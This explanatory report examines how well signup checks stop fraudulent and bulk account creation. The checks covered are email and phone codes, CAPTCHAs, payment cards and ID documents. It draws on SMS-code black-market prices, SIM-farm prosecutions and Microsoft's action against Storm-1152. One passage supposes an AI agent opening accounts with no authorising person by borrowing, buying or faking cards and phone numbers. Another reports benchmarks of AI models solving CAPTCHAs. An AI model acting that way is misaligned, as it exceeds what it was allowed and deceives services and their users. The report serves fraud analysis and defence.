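# How reliably signup identity checks stop fraudulent and automated account creation

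## What do signup checks prove, and how is their reliability measured?

A signup check is any test that an online service applies before letting a new customer use an account. Checks range from a code sent by email to a passport photograph with a video of the applicant's face. Banks, shops, social networks and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power over the internet) use them mainly to keep out fraudsters and software that opens accounts in bulk. It is hard to establish how well the checks work, because each one proves less than it seems to and many of the published figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

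Opening an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, involves most of the common checks. AWS emails the customer a code, which the customer must type in. The customer then chooses a password, gives a name and postal address, and enters a payment card. Signup cannot continue without a valid payment method. AWS tests the card by placing a hold for a small sum on it for three to five days, and the address must match the one in the bank's records. AWS may also send a second code by text message, and it sometimes adds a CAPTCHA, a puzzle or hidden behavioural test meant to let people through and stop software. The account usually works within minutes.

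Services concentrate on newcomers because a new account has no record to judge. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that fake accounts drive payment card testing, bonus fraud and the takeover of other people's accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that free trials and free computing credits attract people who want to claim them more than once. Customers whom a service has expelled can also come back under another name. Debtors can try the same thing, so Google Cloud requires anyone with an unpaid balance to clear it before opening a new billing account. Szell (2026), posting for a small social-media server for data scientists, reported that AI bots had increased attempted signups by more than 1,000% within weeks. The server added a rule, "Only human users", but Szell expected the bots to ignore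 it.

Few services expect to stop every false account. The security checklist *Account verification process* describes the usual aim as making automated signup too expensive for spam to be profitable, while keeping it easy enough that honest customers do not give up. According to the checklist, an attacker with enough money at stake can defeat every method it lists, including government ID.

### The one fact behind each check

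Entering a code sent by email shows that the applicant can read one mailbox. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical standard for digital identity, makes no stronger claim for the check. Mailboxes are also cheap. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014), a study led by Google researchers, found sellers charging $5 to $8 per thousand.

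Entering a code sent by text message shows that someone controls a phone number, but only around the time the code arrives. The US guidelines allow such a code to remain valid for at most ten minutes. An account verified this way is called a phone-verified account. Sellers in the SMS verification market rent out numbers just long enough to receive a code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports an average price of 26 cents for a US number. Many of these sellers rely on SIM farms, equipment that runs many SIM cards at once. Thomas and colleagues found that abusers kept access to a number for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept theirs for a month.

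Passing a CAPTCHA shows that someone or something solved a puzzle, or behaved on the page as people usually do. Solving services sell the answers, using paid workers, software or both. In the Google study, whoever registered the abusive accounts answered 96% of their CAPTCHAs correctly, which the researchers took as a sign of human solvers. If the researchers were right, the CAPTCHAs correctly detected people but did not prevent the abusive registrations.

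A payment card check shows that the person signing up has access to funds through a card the bank will currently honour, but not whose card it is. Google asks some customers for an image of the card or a bank statement to show that they are the "authorized owner" (*Verify payment information to continue*), which would be unnecessary if a working card proved ownership.

Document verification means checking an identity document, usually along with a photo or video of the holder's face. Banks do it under know your customer (KYC) rules, which legally require them to establish who a customer is before providing service. Other companies do it when something looks wrong or the stakes are high. Google, for instance, may require business customers to send a government photo ID (*Verify your payment information*).

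Temoshok and colleagues divide identity checking into three steps. The examiner collects enough details to single out one individual (resolution), confirms that the document and its details are genuine (validation), and confirms that the applicant is the person to whom the authority issued it (verification). A forged driving licence should fail at validation, and a stolen one at verification. For remote applicants, verification often relies on a liveness check, which tests whether the face before the camera is a live person rather than a recording, mask or generated video. It is less clear which step should catch a synthetic identity, an invented person built from real and false details, such as a genuine identity number with a made-up name, because some of what the examiner looks up will be true. An applicant who passes all three steps has shown that they possess a document and that their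 face matches it.

These facts don't show who or what will use the account the next day. AWS recommends that new customers install a tool that lets an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own, manage their computing resources. The agent uses the owner's credentials, on an account that a person may have opened in the ordinary way. Adler and colleagues also foresee abuse through "authentication farms", where people pass checks for a living and hand the accounts over to AI.

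### Four questions that look like one

When a service says it has "verified" a customer, it may have answered any of four questions: whether the customer is a person, which person they are, whether they are new to the service, and whether they intended to sign up.

Adler and colleagues distinguish between showing that there is a person behind an account and showing who that person is. A selfie with a driving licence shows both, which is far more than a discussion forum needs. Whether the person has already signed up is a separate question. Someone with ten phones is a person, and may even sign up under a real name, but should not get ten free trials. Adler and colleagues argue that phone numbers and email addresses cannot prevent this because they are not scarce enough to show that one holder is distinct from the next. They propose a credential that a trusted body issues at most once to each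 person, and that lets a service count how often the holder has signed up without learning the holder's name. Because they are promoting an alternative, they have reason to dwell on the failings of existing checks, but their argument about scarcity holds whether or not anyone adopts their credential.

Whether the person intended to open the account gets the least attention. Temoshok and colleagues list, among other threats, a person who sends identity documents to a fraudster posing as an employer. The person, document and face are all real, but the victim does not know that an account exists. The problem also arises with legitimate intermediaries. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, cites roughly 275,000 complaints in 2024 that someone had enrolled consumers in health insurance, or changed their plans, without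 their consent.

The table below sets the checks against the questions on the generous assumption that nobody has forged, rented or stolen anything.

| Check | A person? | Which person? | New here? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email code | No | No | The mailbox is new | Someone reading the mailbox agreed |
| Phone code | No | Only if the phone company knows and tells | The number is new | Someone holding the phone agreed |
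| CAPTCHA | Perhaps, if software cannot solve it | No | No | No |
| Payment card | No | The cardholder, if the bank confirms the name | The card is new | Not by itself |
| Document and face | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the service compares past customers | The person took part, perhaps under false pretences |

### What there is to measure

The pass rate is the share of attempts of a given kind that get through a check. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts with codes from one large seller, 21% of attempts worked. With another seller, over 90% did. Facebook's check was the same in both cases, and much of the difference came from the type of phone number used. Platforms have learned to recognise the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, but they struggle to tell a seller's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. Because a pass rate depends on both the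 check and the attacker, a figure for the reliability of phone codes means little without information about who was trying to get through.

A false rejection happens when a check turns away a legitimate customer. Judging by Google Cloud's advice to people whose signup has failed, these customers include users of a VPN (a service that conceals where a connection comes from), people with ad-blockers, holders of prepaid cards, and people whose billing address differs from the one their bank has on file.

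The price of a usable account is the average cost of obtaining one working account, including failed attempts. At a pass rate of 21%, a buyer needs nearly five attempts for each success, so cheap codes from an unreliable seller can cost more per working account than expensive codes that usually work.

Displacement is abuse that moves to another provider or country when one tightens its checks. The Cambridge team reports that after Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, sellers had suspended Russian numbers by September 2025, but vendors operating from Russia still offered numbers from elsewhere. Few cases are as clear as this one. *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026), an advisory from IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent social networks, describes a Russian state-sponsored network that had opened accounts on one family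 of servers for more than a year. In November 2026 it switched to another family, where it seeks out servers with open registration. The switch looks like displacement, but IFTAS gives no cause for it, and the network may just have wanted a new audience.

NIST, the agency that publishes the US guidelines, suggests that organisations track pass and failure rates, suspected and confirmed fraud, how long applicants take to finish, and how quickly they answer complaints. A service that tracks only fraud can reduce it by refusing more people.

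### Where the figures come from

Black-market prices are the easiest evidence to gather because sellers advertise them. A check that is harder to pass should make accounts more expensive. Thomas and colleagues found that the price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40% while abusers were exploiting a gap in the defences, then recovered once Google had closed it. They recommend using prices as an early warning. However, demand also affects prices. The Cambridge team found that prices rose by 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts in the month before national elections, and attributes this to demand, not better checks. Prices also provide no information about people who don't buy accounts on the market, and the team suspects that state actors often run their own equipment.

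Researchers can also buy the accounts. Thomas and colleagues bought 2,217 from seven merchants. All of them worked on delivery, and Google disabled 68% within a month. Merchants deliver only the accounts they manage to create and don't report failed attempts, so the perfect delivery rate doesn't show how many signups Google blocked. The 68% measures Google's detection of accounts after signup.

Covert test applications avoid the merchant's selection because the testers know exactly how many attempts they made. GAO applied for subsidised health insurance in the names of invented people. The federal marketplace approved all four applicants for 2024, and 18 of the 20 for 2025 still had coverage in September 2025. GAO warns that the results "cannot be generalized" to enrollees at large. They are even weaker evidence about bulk fraud, because two dozen carefully prepared applications will not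 trigger alarms designed to detect thousands of hasty ones.

Laboratory benchmarks offer large samples and repeatable conditions, but they can omit signals that real signup checks use. A test that feeds CAPTCHA images to a program measures puzzle-solving, whereas Google Cloud also analyses the applicant's network and browser during signup, and outsiders cannot reproduce those hidden signals. A program with a near-perfect laboratory score may therefore still fail to open an account. Results also become outdated as attackers adapt. IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026), a log of one wave of bulk registrations, records an attack that changed approach several times within days and quickly overcame each countermeasure.

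Companies' own counts of blocked signups are the most common figures and the least informative. One administrator hit by that same wave reported that a new rule had stopped 59 attempts in about eight hours. The number is no doubt accurate, but it leaves out any attempt that did not match the rule. Larger counts have the same limitation. Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (roughly, "a million banned bots a day, and no use"), complains that TikTok removes fake likes and spam by the billion, while there is hardly any precise data on the effects of influence operations.

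Blocked signups also include honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million applications, 2% of them fraudulent, and that its check blocks 90% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly blocks 3% of the legitimate ones. The service can then report 47,400 blocked signups, but only 18,000 are fraudulent and the other 29,400 are legitimate customers. The 2,000 fraudulent applications that get through are not counted. If attacks double the following year, the reported figure rises even though the check is no better.

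Companies that sell checks have a further reason to be selective about the figures they publish, and some benefit from criticizing older products. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) says that fraudsters increasingly use AI to get past checks that look at each request in isolation. This may well be true, but the post is an advertisement for Cloudflare's new tool, which follows accounts over time.

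### Three applicants

A check can be effective against one kind of applicant and useless against another. Most signup checks were developed to stop fraudsters who want thousands of accounts. Signup is a business expense for them, so a check succeeds if it makes a usable account cost more than the account will earn, even if every instance of the check can be beaten. Nobody knows precisely how large this business is. Adler and colleagues cite one estimate that the underground trade in account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

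By contrast, an AI agent acting for its owner opens a delegated account, meaning one opened with the authority of an identified person or company. The agent may need only one account, and it can use the owner's genuine phone, card and, if necessary, passport. A few cents or dollars of extra cost would not deter the owner. A CAPTCHA that blocks this agent correctly detects software but also turns away a customer who intended to sign up and can take responsibility for the account. Existing standards offer little help, since the US guidelines define an applicant only as a natural person.

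A self-opened account is one that an AI agent opens without authorisation from any identified person or company. Such an agent may also need only one account, so a check that works by making bulk signups unprofitable won't stop it. It has no bank card, document or face of its own, so it must borrow, buy or fake them. If it succeeds, the service receives a valid card and a correct phone code, just as it would from an agent sent by its owner.

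## Does a code sent to a phone stop fake accounts?

A phone number is among the cheapest things an applicant might borrow, buy or fake. In the year to July 2025, sellers in the SMS verification market charged an average of ten cents for the use of a British number and about five dollars for a Japanese one. Phone codes help somewhat, because someone who wants ten thousand accounts has to keep paying for numbers, and Google once managed to push the price up. But the evidence suggests that a phone code adds only a modest cost to each fake account, and nobody has yet shown that a company or a government can keep that cost high for long.

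### Why a phone number seemed hard to get

Phone codes became popular because phone numbers used to cost money. A mobile number came with a SIM card, the chip that identifies a subscriber to a phone company, and the card needed a handset. Reaves, Vargas and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing the Security of the SMS Ecosystem with Public Gateways* that a number was once tied to a specific device and expensive to obtain. A service that allowed a few accounts per number could therefore limit a fraudster to a few accounts per phone.

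A text message may now pass through several companies and arrive on a web page or in an app without touching a mobile network. Apps offer second numbers free or at low cost, and wholesalers supply businesses with thousands of numbers at a time. These internet numbers, also called VoIP numbers, don't have to be tied to a particular phone, place or customer.

Even so, asking for a code made fake accounts more expensive. Thomas and colleagues found that accounts with a verified phone number sold for 10 to 100 times as much as accounts without one. Phone-verified Google accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand, or roughly 9 to 50 cents each. That price would deter a spammer who expects to earn a cent or two from an account before Google closes it, but not someone who hopes to defraud a single victim of several hundred dollars.

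### Where sellers get their numbers

Many sellers buy SIM cards in bulk. Thomas and colleagues found cards on sale for $140 to $420 per thousand. Abusers used them repeatedly, and fewer than 30% of the phone numbers in the Google data were unique. A code can cost less than the card that receives it because one card can receive codes for many services. According to Anton Dek, co-lead author of the University of Cambridge study of this market, sellers recover the cost of a card from codes for sought-after apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit by using the same card to sell codes for hundreds of other platforms.

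Larger sellers run their cards in SIM farms, devices that can use five or more SIM cards, either at once or in turn (Jackson, 2026, *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*). Malware can also supply numbers by intercepting the codes sent to other people's phones. These numbers belong to genuine subscribers with ordinary histories, so the online service has little reason to refuse them.

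Public gateways offer other phone numbers for free. These websites list the numbers and publish every text message sent to them, including signup codes. Reaves and colleagues collected 900,655 messages from eight gateways over 28 months, covering more than 600 numbers in 31 countries. They concluded that people used the gateways mainly to get around phone checks on new accounts. Five of the eight gateways also sold private numbers.

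Gateway numbers are public, so an online service could in principle collect and block them all. But Reaves and colleagues expected this kind of evasion to remain difficult to detect and prevent, and they saw little change in behaviour over the 28 months. Five years later, Moreno and colleagues (2023) found in *Your Code is 0000* that shared public numbers could still be used to create fraudulent accounts on all major internet platforms.

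### How Google pushed the price back up

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) is the most detailed study of how a company fought fake accounts, though it is now twelve years old. Thomas and colleagues tracked the trade in phone-verified Google accounts for ten months and bought 4,695 of them in two rounds. Google also gave them a random sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts it had disabled for abuse, with the phone company and country behind each number.

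American numbers accounted for 27% of the disabled accounts, Indian numbers for 22% and Indonesian numbers for 12%. More than 1,000 phone companies appeared in the data, but ten supplied the numbers for half of the abusive accounts. The largest source by far, at 20% of the accounts, was Bandwidth.com, an American company that provides internet numbers to many other services. The ordinary mobile numbers tended to come from places where people also solve CAPTCHAs for a living, and the researchers suspected that similar workforces were handling the phone codes.

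For a time, abusers could combine free services to turn one solved CAPTCHA into as many as 25 phone-verified accounts. Between October and January, this method produced 60 to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled. Phone verification was supposed to cost abusers the price of a phone, but this method reduced that to a fraction of the price of solving a CAPTCHA. The loophole coincided with a 30 to 40% fall in the price of Google accounts.

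In January Google blocked the internet phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It limited all other known internet numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to one account each. The price rose back to its level before the gap opened.

In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts. Only 12% of these used Bandwidth.com numbers, compared with 80% in the earlier purchases. Some used internet phone services that the team had not seen before. Merchants were also registering as many accounts on each number as Google would allow, which suggests that numbers had become harder to get. But they could still fill a large order about three months after the rules changed.

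How long the higher price lasted is unknown because the study ended there. The study also covers a single case with no comparison group, so other things may have moved the market in the same months. Merchants who charged more than $150 per thousand kept their prices steady throughout, so the fall and recovery occurred among cheaper merchants. Still, the change in where the numbers came from is strong evidence that Google's rules had an effect. By closing a gap, the rules returned the price to its old level but did not raise it further. Reaves and colleagues later judged that the countermeasures Thomas's team had proposed would be largely ineffective against the way people use public gateways.

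### What a code costs

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) covers far more of the market than the Google study. In December 2025, Dek and colleagues published an analysis in *Science* of its data from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. They identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. COTSI's *Methodology* lists five vendors whose prices went into the index, but according to the university's announcement, the index uses four at any one time. A program collects each vendor's advertised prices and stock for more than 500 platforms. blue News' *What does a bot army cost?* (2025) gives the number of countries as 197 and adds figures for Turkey and Malta to those the university announced.

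| Country of the phone number | Average price of one code, July 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Turkey | $2.54 |
| Malta | $2.18 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices also differ between platforms. A WhatsApp code costs $1.02 on average worldwide, and a Telegram code costs 89 cents. Amazon codes cost 12 cents, TikTok and LinkedIn codes 11 cents, X and Instagram codes 10 cents, and Facebook, Grindr and Shopify codes 8 cents. Fake engagement is also cheap. An earlier study that Dek co-wrote found that €10 buys about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post.

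These are asking prices, and they don't indicate whether a code will work. One seller's codes for US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time, and another's worked over 90% of the time. If both charged the US average of 26 cents and gave no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second.

COTSI's average also weights each price by the number of codes that the vendor claims to have available, so a vendor with an enormous stock of poor numbers pulls the average down. Of the ten largest vendors, the researchers suspected three of reselling other vendors' codes, which could count the same stock twice, and two of supplying virtual numbers, which platforms often reject. The five vendors in the index include one suspected vendor of each kind. A usable account therefore probably costs more than the index price, although nobody has measured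 how much more.

Vendors also sell phone codes for platforms including AWS, Google Firebase (a set of cloud tools for app developers) and OpenAI. Opening an AWS account requires a payment card as well, so a phone code removes only one of the obstacles.

### Do SIM prices and identity rules explain the differences?

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. They argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. Their explanation for the prices is plausible, since a vendor who pays more for cards has to charge more for codes. However, the countries they compared differ in many ways, and if the expensive ones have both costly cards and strict ID rules, the comparison cannot show which of the two raises prices.

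Other factors could also explain why prices differ between countries. Platforms may treat numbers from some countries with more suspicion, or fewer vendors may compete there. The average price also depends on which codes are on sale. If vendors stock mostly WhatsApp codes in one country and mostly Facebook codes in another, the first will have a higher average price even if SIM cards cost the same in both.

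Comparing code prices within one country partly tests whether SIM prices explain them, because a SIM card costs the same whatever the platform. Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025), reposted by the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth, reports the index's prices for Malaysian numbers on 23 December 2025. The average code cost 40 cents, but a code for the delivery app Lalamove cost 80 cents and one for the chat service Discord cost one cent. SIM prices cannot explain an 80-fold difference between codes that might arrive on the same card.

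Dek's description of the business explains this better. A vendor only has to recover the cost of a SIM card from the combined sales of all the codes it receives, and it can recover most of that cost from codes for the platforms buyers want most. If SIM cards became more expensive, the vendor might raise the price of WhatsApp codes and keep selling Discord codes for a cent. Expensive SIM cards may therefore do very little to protect an online service that few fraudsters want accounts on.

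Demand also affects prices. Across 61 national elections, the Cambridge team found that prices rose in the 30 days before the vote on only two of eight platforms, Telegram and WhatsApp. Both apps display a user's phone number, so an account that pretends to belong to a local voter needs a local number. On Facebook and Instagram, where other users rarely know which country's number an account used, the team found no link between prices and elections. This supports the researchers' view that influence campaigns were buying accounts, but they did not observe the buyers, and a legitimate campaign that wanted extra local numbers would also increase demand.

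The difference between the two kinds of platform limits what any one country's rules can achieve. Strict Japanese rules make it expensive to pose as a Japanese user on WhatsApp, but they do much less to protect a service that accepts numbers from anywhere, because a buyer can get a British number for about 10 cents instead of paying $4.93 for a Japanese one. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, gives the example of a fake Facebook account registered in Russia and used to post about American elections.

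### Cutting off the supply

Police have tried to reduce the supply of phone numbers by seizing equipment. On 10 October 2025, Latvian officers, working with Europol, the EU's police agency, and investigators from Austria and Estonia, shut down a service that rented out numbers from more than 80 countries. Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru* reports that police seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards. Investigators estimate that the service had helped customers create about 50 million accounts on more than 160 online services. That is 1,250 accounts per seized card, though the operators had presumably used up many other cards.

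Only a small part of this activity has a known victim. Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation* quotes a Europol statement attributing more than 1,700 fraud cases in Austria and 1,500 in Latvia to the network, with combined losses of nearly €5 million. Customers elsewhere may have done much more damage, or may have used most of their accounts for nothing worse than fake likes. The month before the operation, the US Secret Service disrupted a similar network of more than 300 servers around New York, according to CyberScoop.

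It is unclear whether codes became more expensive after the operation. The data in the *Science* paper end in July 2025, before it took place. The index has continued since then, but there seems to be no published comparison of prices before and after the operation. The Malaysian figures, from ten weeks after it, show that vendors were still selling codes, some for a cent, but without a figure from September they cannot show whether the price had risen.

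Britain has gone further and banned SIM farms. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025), an assessment of the law's effects on business, describes two new offences, supplying a SIM farm and possessing one. A person with a good reason has a defence, as does a supplier who made adequate checks on the buyer. The maximum penalty is an unlimited fine in England and Wales and £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Ministers can extend the ban to other technologies that criminals are likely to use for fraud.

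The ban is too new to judge. The Cambridge announcement dates the legislation to April 2025, but the bill did not become law until 29 April 2026, according to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Home Office published *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), its guidance for police and the public, in July, and Jackson reported in early November that the ban had just taken effect. Jackson also describes an investigation that involved eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details, but it concerned fraudulent text messages to the public and is weak evidence about signup codes. The Cambridge researchers have suggested using their index to track the law's effects, and the 10-cent average for British numbers provides a baseline.

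The British law against possessing SIM farms may have only a limited effect. The Latvian farm held SIM cards from many countries, and the law will not apply to a British card in a machine abroad. Sellers can also use equipment that falls outside Jackson's definition of a SIM farm. *Ahmedabad Cyber Police bust ‘Boss Scam’ ring* (Singh, 2026) describes an Indian case in which the suspects used devices that held four cards each, one short of the threshold. *Mumbai Cyber Crime* (Apraj, 2026) reports that police seized 669 SIM cards and 100 mobile handsets from a group that allegedly supplied fake WhatsApp accounts to investment fraudsters. Such equipment is slower to run, which should raise costs, but it would be hard to ban.

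Vendors sometimes disappear without any announced police action. News Anarchist's *SMS-Activate is gone* (2026), an anonymous post and weak evidence, discusses the closure of one of the larger sellers. The reasons are unclear, and another seller claims to have taken over the same infrastructure. If that is true, customers can still buy much the same service under another name. Russia's ban on registering accounts for third parties had a clearer result, taking Russian numbers off the market. A similar law elsewhere might have less influence over vendors, because many appear to operate from Russia, where the authorities can reach them.

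### Making people register their SIM cards

Another approach is to require everyone who gets a SIM card to prove who they are. In theory, vendors could then no longer buy cards anonymously by the thousand, and the phone company would have a name for whoever misused a number. India has such a system, with biometric checks, but police reports there show one way it fails.

Ahmedabad police traced a fraud of 15 million rupees to a man who sold SIM cards for several phone companies. They accuse him of using customers' biometric data to activate extra cards in their names without their knowledge. Singh reports that over about five years he sold some 21,000 codes for shopping and gaming services at about 100 rupees each, and 900 WhatsApp codes at about 250 rupees each. Police seized almost 4,500 cards and linked them to 251 complaints from 26 states.

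Several other cases are similar. Prokerala's *Delhi telecom agent arrested for illegally activating SIM cards for cyber fraudsters* (2026) describes a licensed agent at a roadside stall who, police say, admitted to activating extra SIM cards with genuine customers' documents and biometrics. He sold the cards for 500 to 600 rupees each. Bhatkhande's *Pimpri-Chinchwad Police Bust Interstate SIM Card Racket Linked To Dubai Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports seven arrests over the alleged supply of 10,000 to 12,000 Indian cards to a network in Dubai.

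Registration may still have made numbers more expensive. The Ahmedabad price of 100 rupees is roughly a dollar, about four times the average for an American number in the Cambridge index, and the WhatsApp price was more than double the world average. The comparison is rough because the Indian figures come from a police account of one operation, while the index covers large international vendors. The arrests also can't show how common the practice is, since police reports don't include vendors whom registration deterred. But they show that a corrupt agent can produce a card that looks properly registered, and a fraud investigator who looks up the number finds a record for an innocent customer.

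India has tightened the rules again. *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that since 24 August 2026 phone companies have had to enforce a limit of nine SIM cards per person, or six in Jammu and Kashmir, Assam and the North-East. They had until 30 November to introduce real-time checks. The limit would stop one person from registering thousands of cards. It would do less against an agent who adds one or two cards to each customer's name, because 500 customers with nine cards each would be enough for 4,500 cards, and a busy agent could spread them over many more customers. People who checked how many cards were in their own name would have a better chance of noticing the extra ones.

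### Who cannot get through

Phone codes exclude some honest customers. Someone without a mobile phone may not be able to get the text, and someone who shares a phone may be blocked because a relative has already used the number. Figures on fraud and failed codes tend to leave these people out, because many give up before they enter a number.

Legitimate users with internet phone numbers are easier to count. Thomas and colleagues calculated what share of the Google registrations from each phone company were legitimate. Bandwidth.com was the worst source of abuse, but 41% of its registrations were legitimate. If Google had refused all of its numbers, it would have blocked about seven legitimate registrations for every ten abusive ones.

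Blocking ordinary phone companies in the same way would have refused far more honest customers. An Indonesian company was the second-largest source of abusive accounts, but 91% of its registrations were legitimate, so a block would have refused about ten honest customers for each abusive one. At Bharti, an Indian company in third place, 98% were legitimate, so a block would have refused 49 honest customers for each abusive one. This may be why Google limited some Indian and Indonesian numbers to a single account instead of blocking them. That limit still affects mostly honest people, and it is hardest on families who share a phone.

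Some customers prefer not to share their phone number. *Your Code is 0000* notes that people use shared public numbers for privacy as well as for fraud, and several of the gateways that Reaves and colleagues studied advertised themselves as a way to avoid spam. A service that blocks these numbers will stop some fraudsters, but it will also turn away people who want to post anonymously, because it can't tell the two groups apart by number. Fraudsters can also get around the block by renting a private number for a few cents more.

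## Can CAPTCHAs still keep software out?

A CAPTCHA doesn't ask for a phone number, so it seems better suited to customers who want to stay anonymous, and it should take an honest person only a few seconds. But solving one is no longer good evidence that a visitor is human. By late 2026, the strongest AI models could solve most ordinary CAPTCHA puzzles and about three quarters of a set that researchers had designed to exploit a known weakness in such models. Modern CAPTCHAs also score how a visitor behaves, and this hidden check still catches some software that gives the right answers, though outsiders can seldom measure how much it catches on real signup pages.

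### The puzzle and the hidden score

Early CAPTCHAs, from about 2003, required visitors to type distorted letters. By 2014, software could read the letters with over 99% accuracy. Google, which runs reCAPTCHA, had already begun replacing the letters with photographs, and that year it added a hidden check. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) reports that more than 13 million websites used reCAPTCHA in 2023.

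On a site that uses reCAPTCHA v2, the visitor first ticks a box to say they are not a robot. The browser then sends information to Google, which either lets the visitor through or shows a grid of photographs and asks for every square that contains, say, a motorcycle. Earlier research cited by Searles and colleagues found that this information included cookies (small files that websites leave in a browser), browsing history, screen size and mouse movements. A service can also check the network address, since a thousand applications from one address are suspicious regardless of who solves the puzzles. Some CAPTCHAs rely entirely on such signals and show the visitor nothing, so a check may collect a lot of information without asking for any personal details.

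The hidden score is the only check most ordinary visitors face. Searles and colleagues added reCAPTCHA v2 to a page where University of California, Irvine students create accounts and recover passwords. Over about 13 months, Google approved 7,629 of 9,538 sessions (80%) without showing any photographs.

A program can therefore pick out every motorcycle and still fail because it doesn't move the mouse like a person. A program that resembles an ordinary visitor may never have to solve a puzzle. According to Searles and colleagues, bots could beat both the photo puzzles and the hidden score by 2016, though Google has presumably changed its scoring since.

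### Paying someone else to solve it

A CAPTCHA does little to show that whoever solved it is also the person signing up. When a visitor passes, the CAPTCHA company issues a token, a short-lived receipt that the website accepts as proof. Solving services sell these tokens as well as answers. Buyers care about price, speed and success rate, not whether a person or a program did the solving. Someone who opens accounts in bulk can pay a small fee per account to get past the CAPTCHA.

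The best-documented recent case is Storm-1152, Microsoft's name for a group based in Vietnam. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* reports that the group created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts for sale. It also ran a CAPTCHA-solving service with a public website and customer support. Bots collected CAPTCHA tokens in bulk, and customers used them before they expired. GeekWire's *Microsoft targets CAPTCHA-cracking bot ring allegedly responsible for 750M bogus accounts* adds that, according to Microsoft's court complaint, the group got past checks at X and Google.

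The fake accounts that got past Microsoft's signup checks also harmed other companies. Several ransomware and extortion groups used them. In March 2023, one of Microsoft's corporate customers suffered outages after fraudsters used a flood of fake accounts to try to claim its free trials. That customer then refused all new signups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, so legitimate users could no longer sign up with those addresses.

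Independent prices for CAPTCHA answers are hard to find, and nothing seems to track them as the Cambridge index tracks prices for phone codes. Microsoft's figures allow a rough guess. The company says Storm-1152 earned "millions of dollars". If that meant $9 million, the group's revenue would be 1.2 cents for each account it created, including anything it earned from selling CAPTCHA answers. The accounts it sold may have brought in more than that each. But if the business was profitable at that revenue, getting an account past the CAPTCHA must have cost the group less than 1.2 cents on average.

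In December 2023, Microsoft announced in *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* that it had disrupted the group's websites. Signup traffic immediately fell by about 60%, which was close to the share of signups that Microsoft or its partners later identified as abusive and Microsoft then suspended. If these figures are right, more than half of new Microsoft accounts had been fake, even though a CAPTCHA protected the signup page.

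The group soon returned with a new website, and Microsoft obtained a second court order in July 2024. A Microsoft spokesperson told CyberScoop that the group had been creating about a million Microsoft accounts a week before the first seizure, and created about a million in total between then and the second order. That is a fall of roughly 97% in the weekly rate. Because the figure covers only one group and one company, we can't tell from it whether customers found other suppliers. But the 60% drop in all signup traffic suggests that no rival immediately replaced the group.

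Microsoft's figures don't quite match, because at a million accounts a week the group would have needed more than 14 years to create 750 million. The group may have worked much faster before Microsoft improved its defences, or the two figures may count different things.

### How well AI models solve the puzzles

Programs that solve one kind of CAPTCHA have existed for years, but a CAPTCHA company could defeat them by switching to another kind. General-purpose AI models have weakened that defence because they can follow the instructions for an unfamiliar puzzle.

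In August 2025, Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented Halligan, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to interpret CAPTCHA puzzles, in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*. They tested it on 26 types of CAPTCHA, chosen partly for their popularity on large websites. It solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles, and more than a quarter of its failures were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels out of place. They also ran Halligan for 30 days inside solving services that rely on human workers, where it solved 70.6% of the unfamiliar puzzles it received. Its median time to carry out a solution was 6.3 seconds, within the 3 to 42 seconds that people take, so speed alone would not have distinguished it from a person.

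Other researchers have since tested newer models. Open CaptchaWorld (Luo and colleagues, 2025) originally had 225 puzzles of 20 kinds. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* used Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle on simulated web pages, and in some runs also checked how the models had clicked and dragged. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 puzzles of 20 kinds. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models, on 125 tasks that require a sense of three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor.

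| Test | Date | Best AI result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open CaptchaWorld | 2025 | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| Teoh and colleagues | August 2025 | 60.7% (Halligan) | – |
| Roundtable | 2025 | 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | – |
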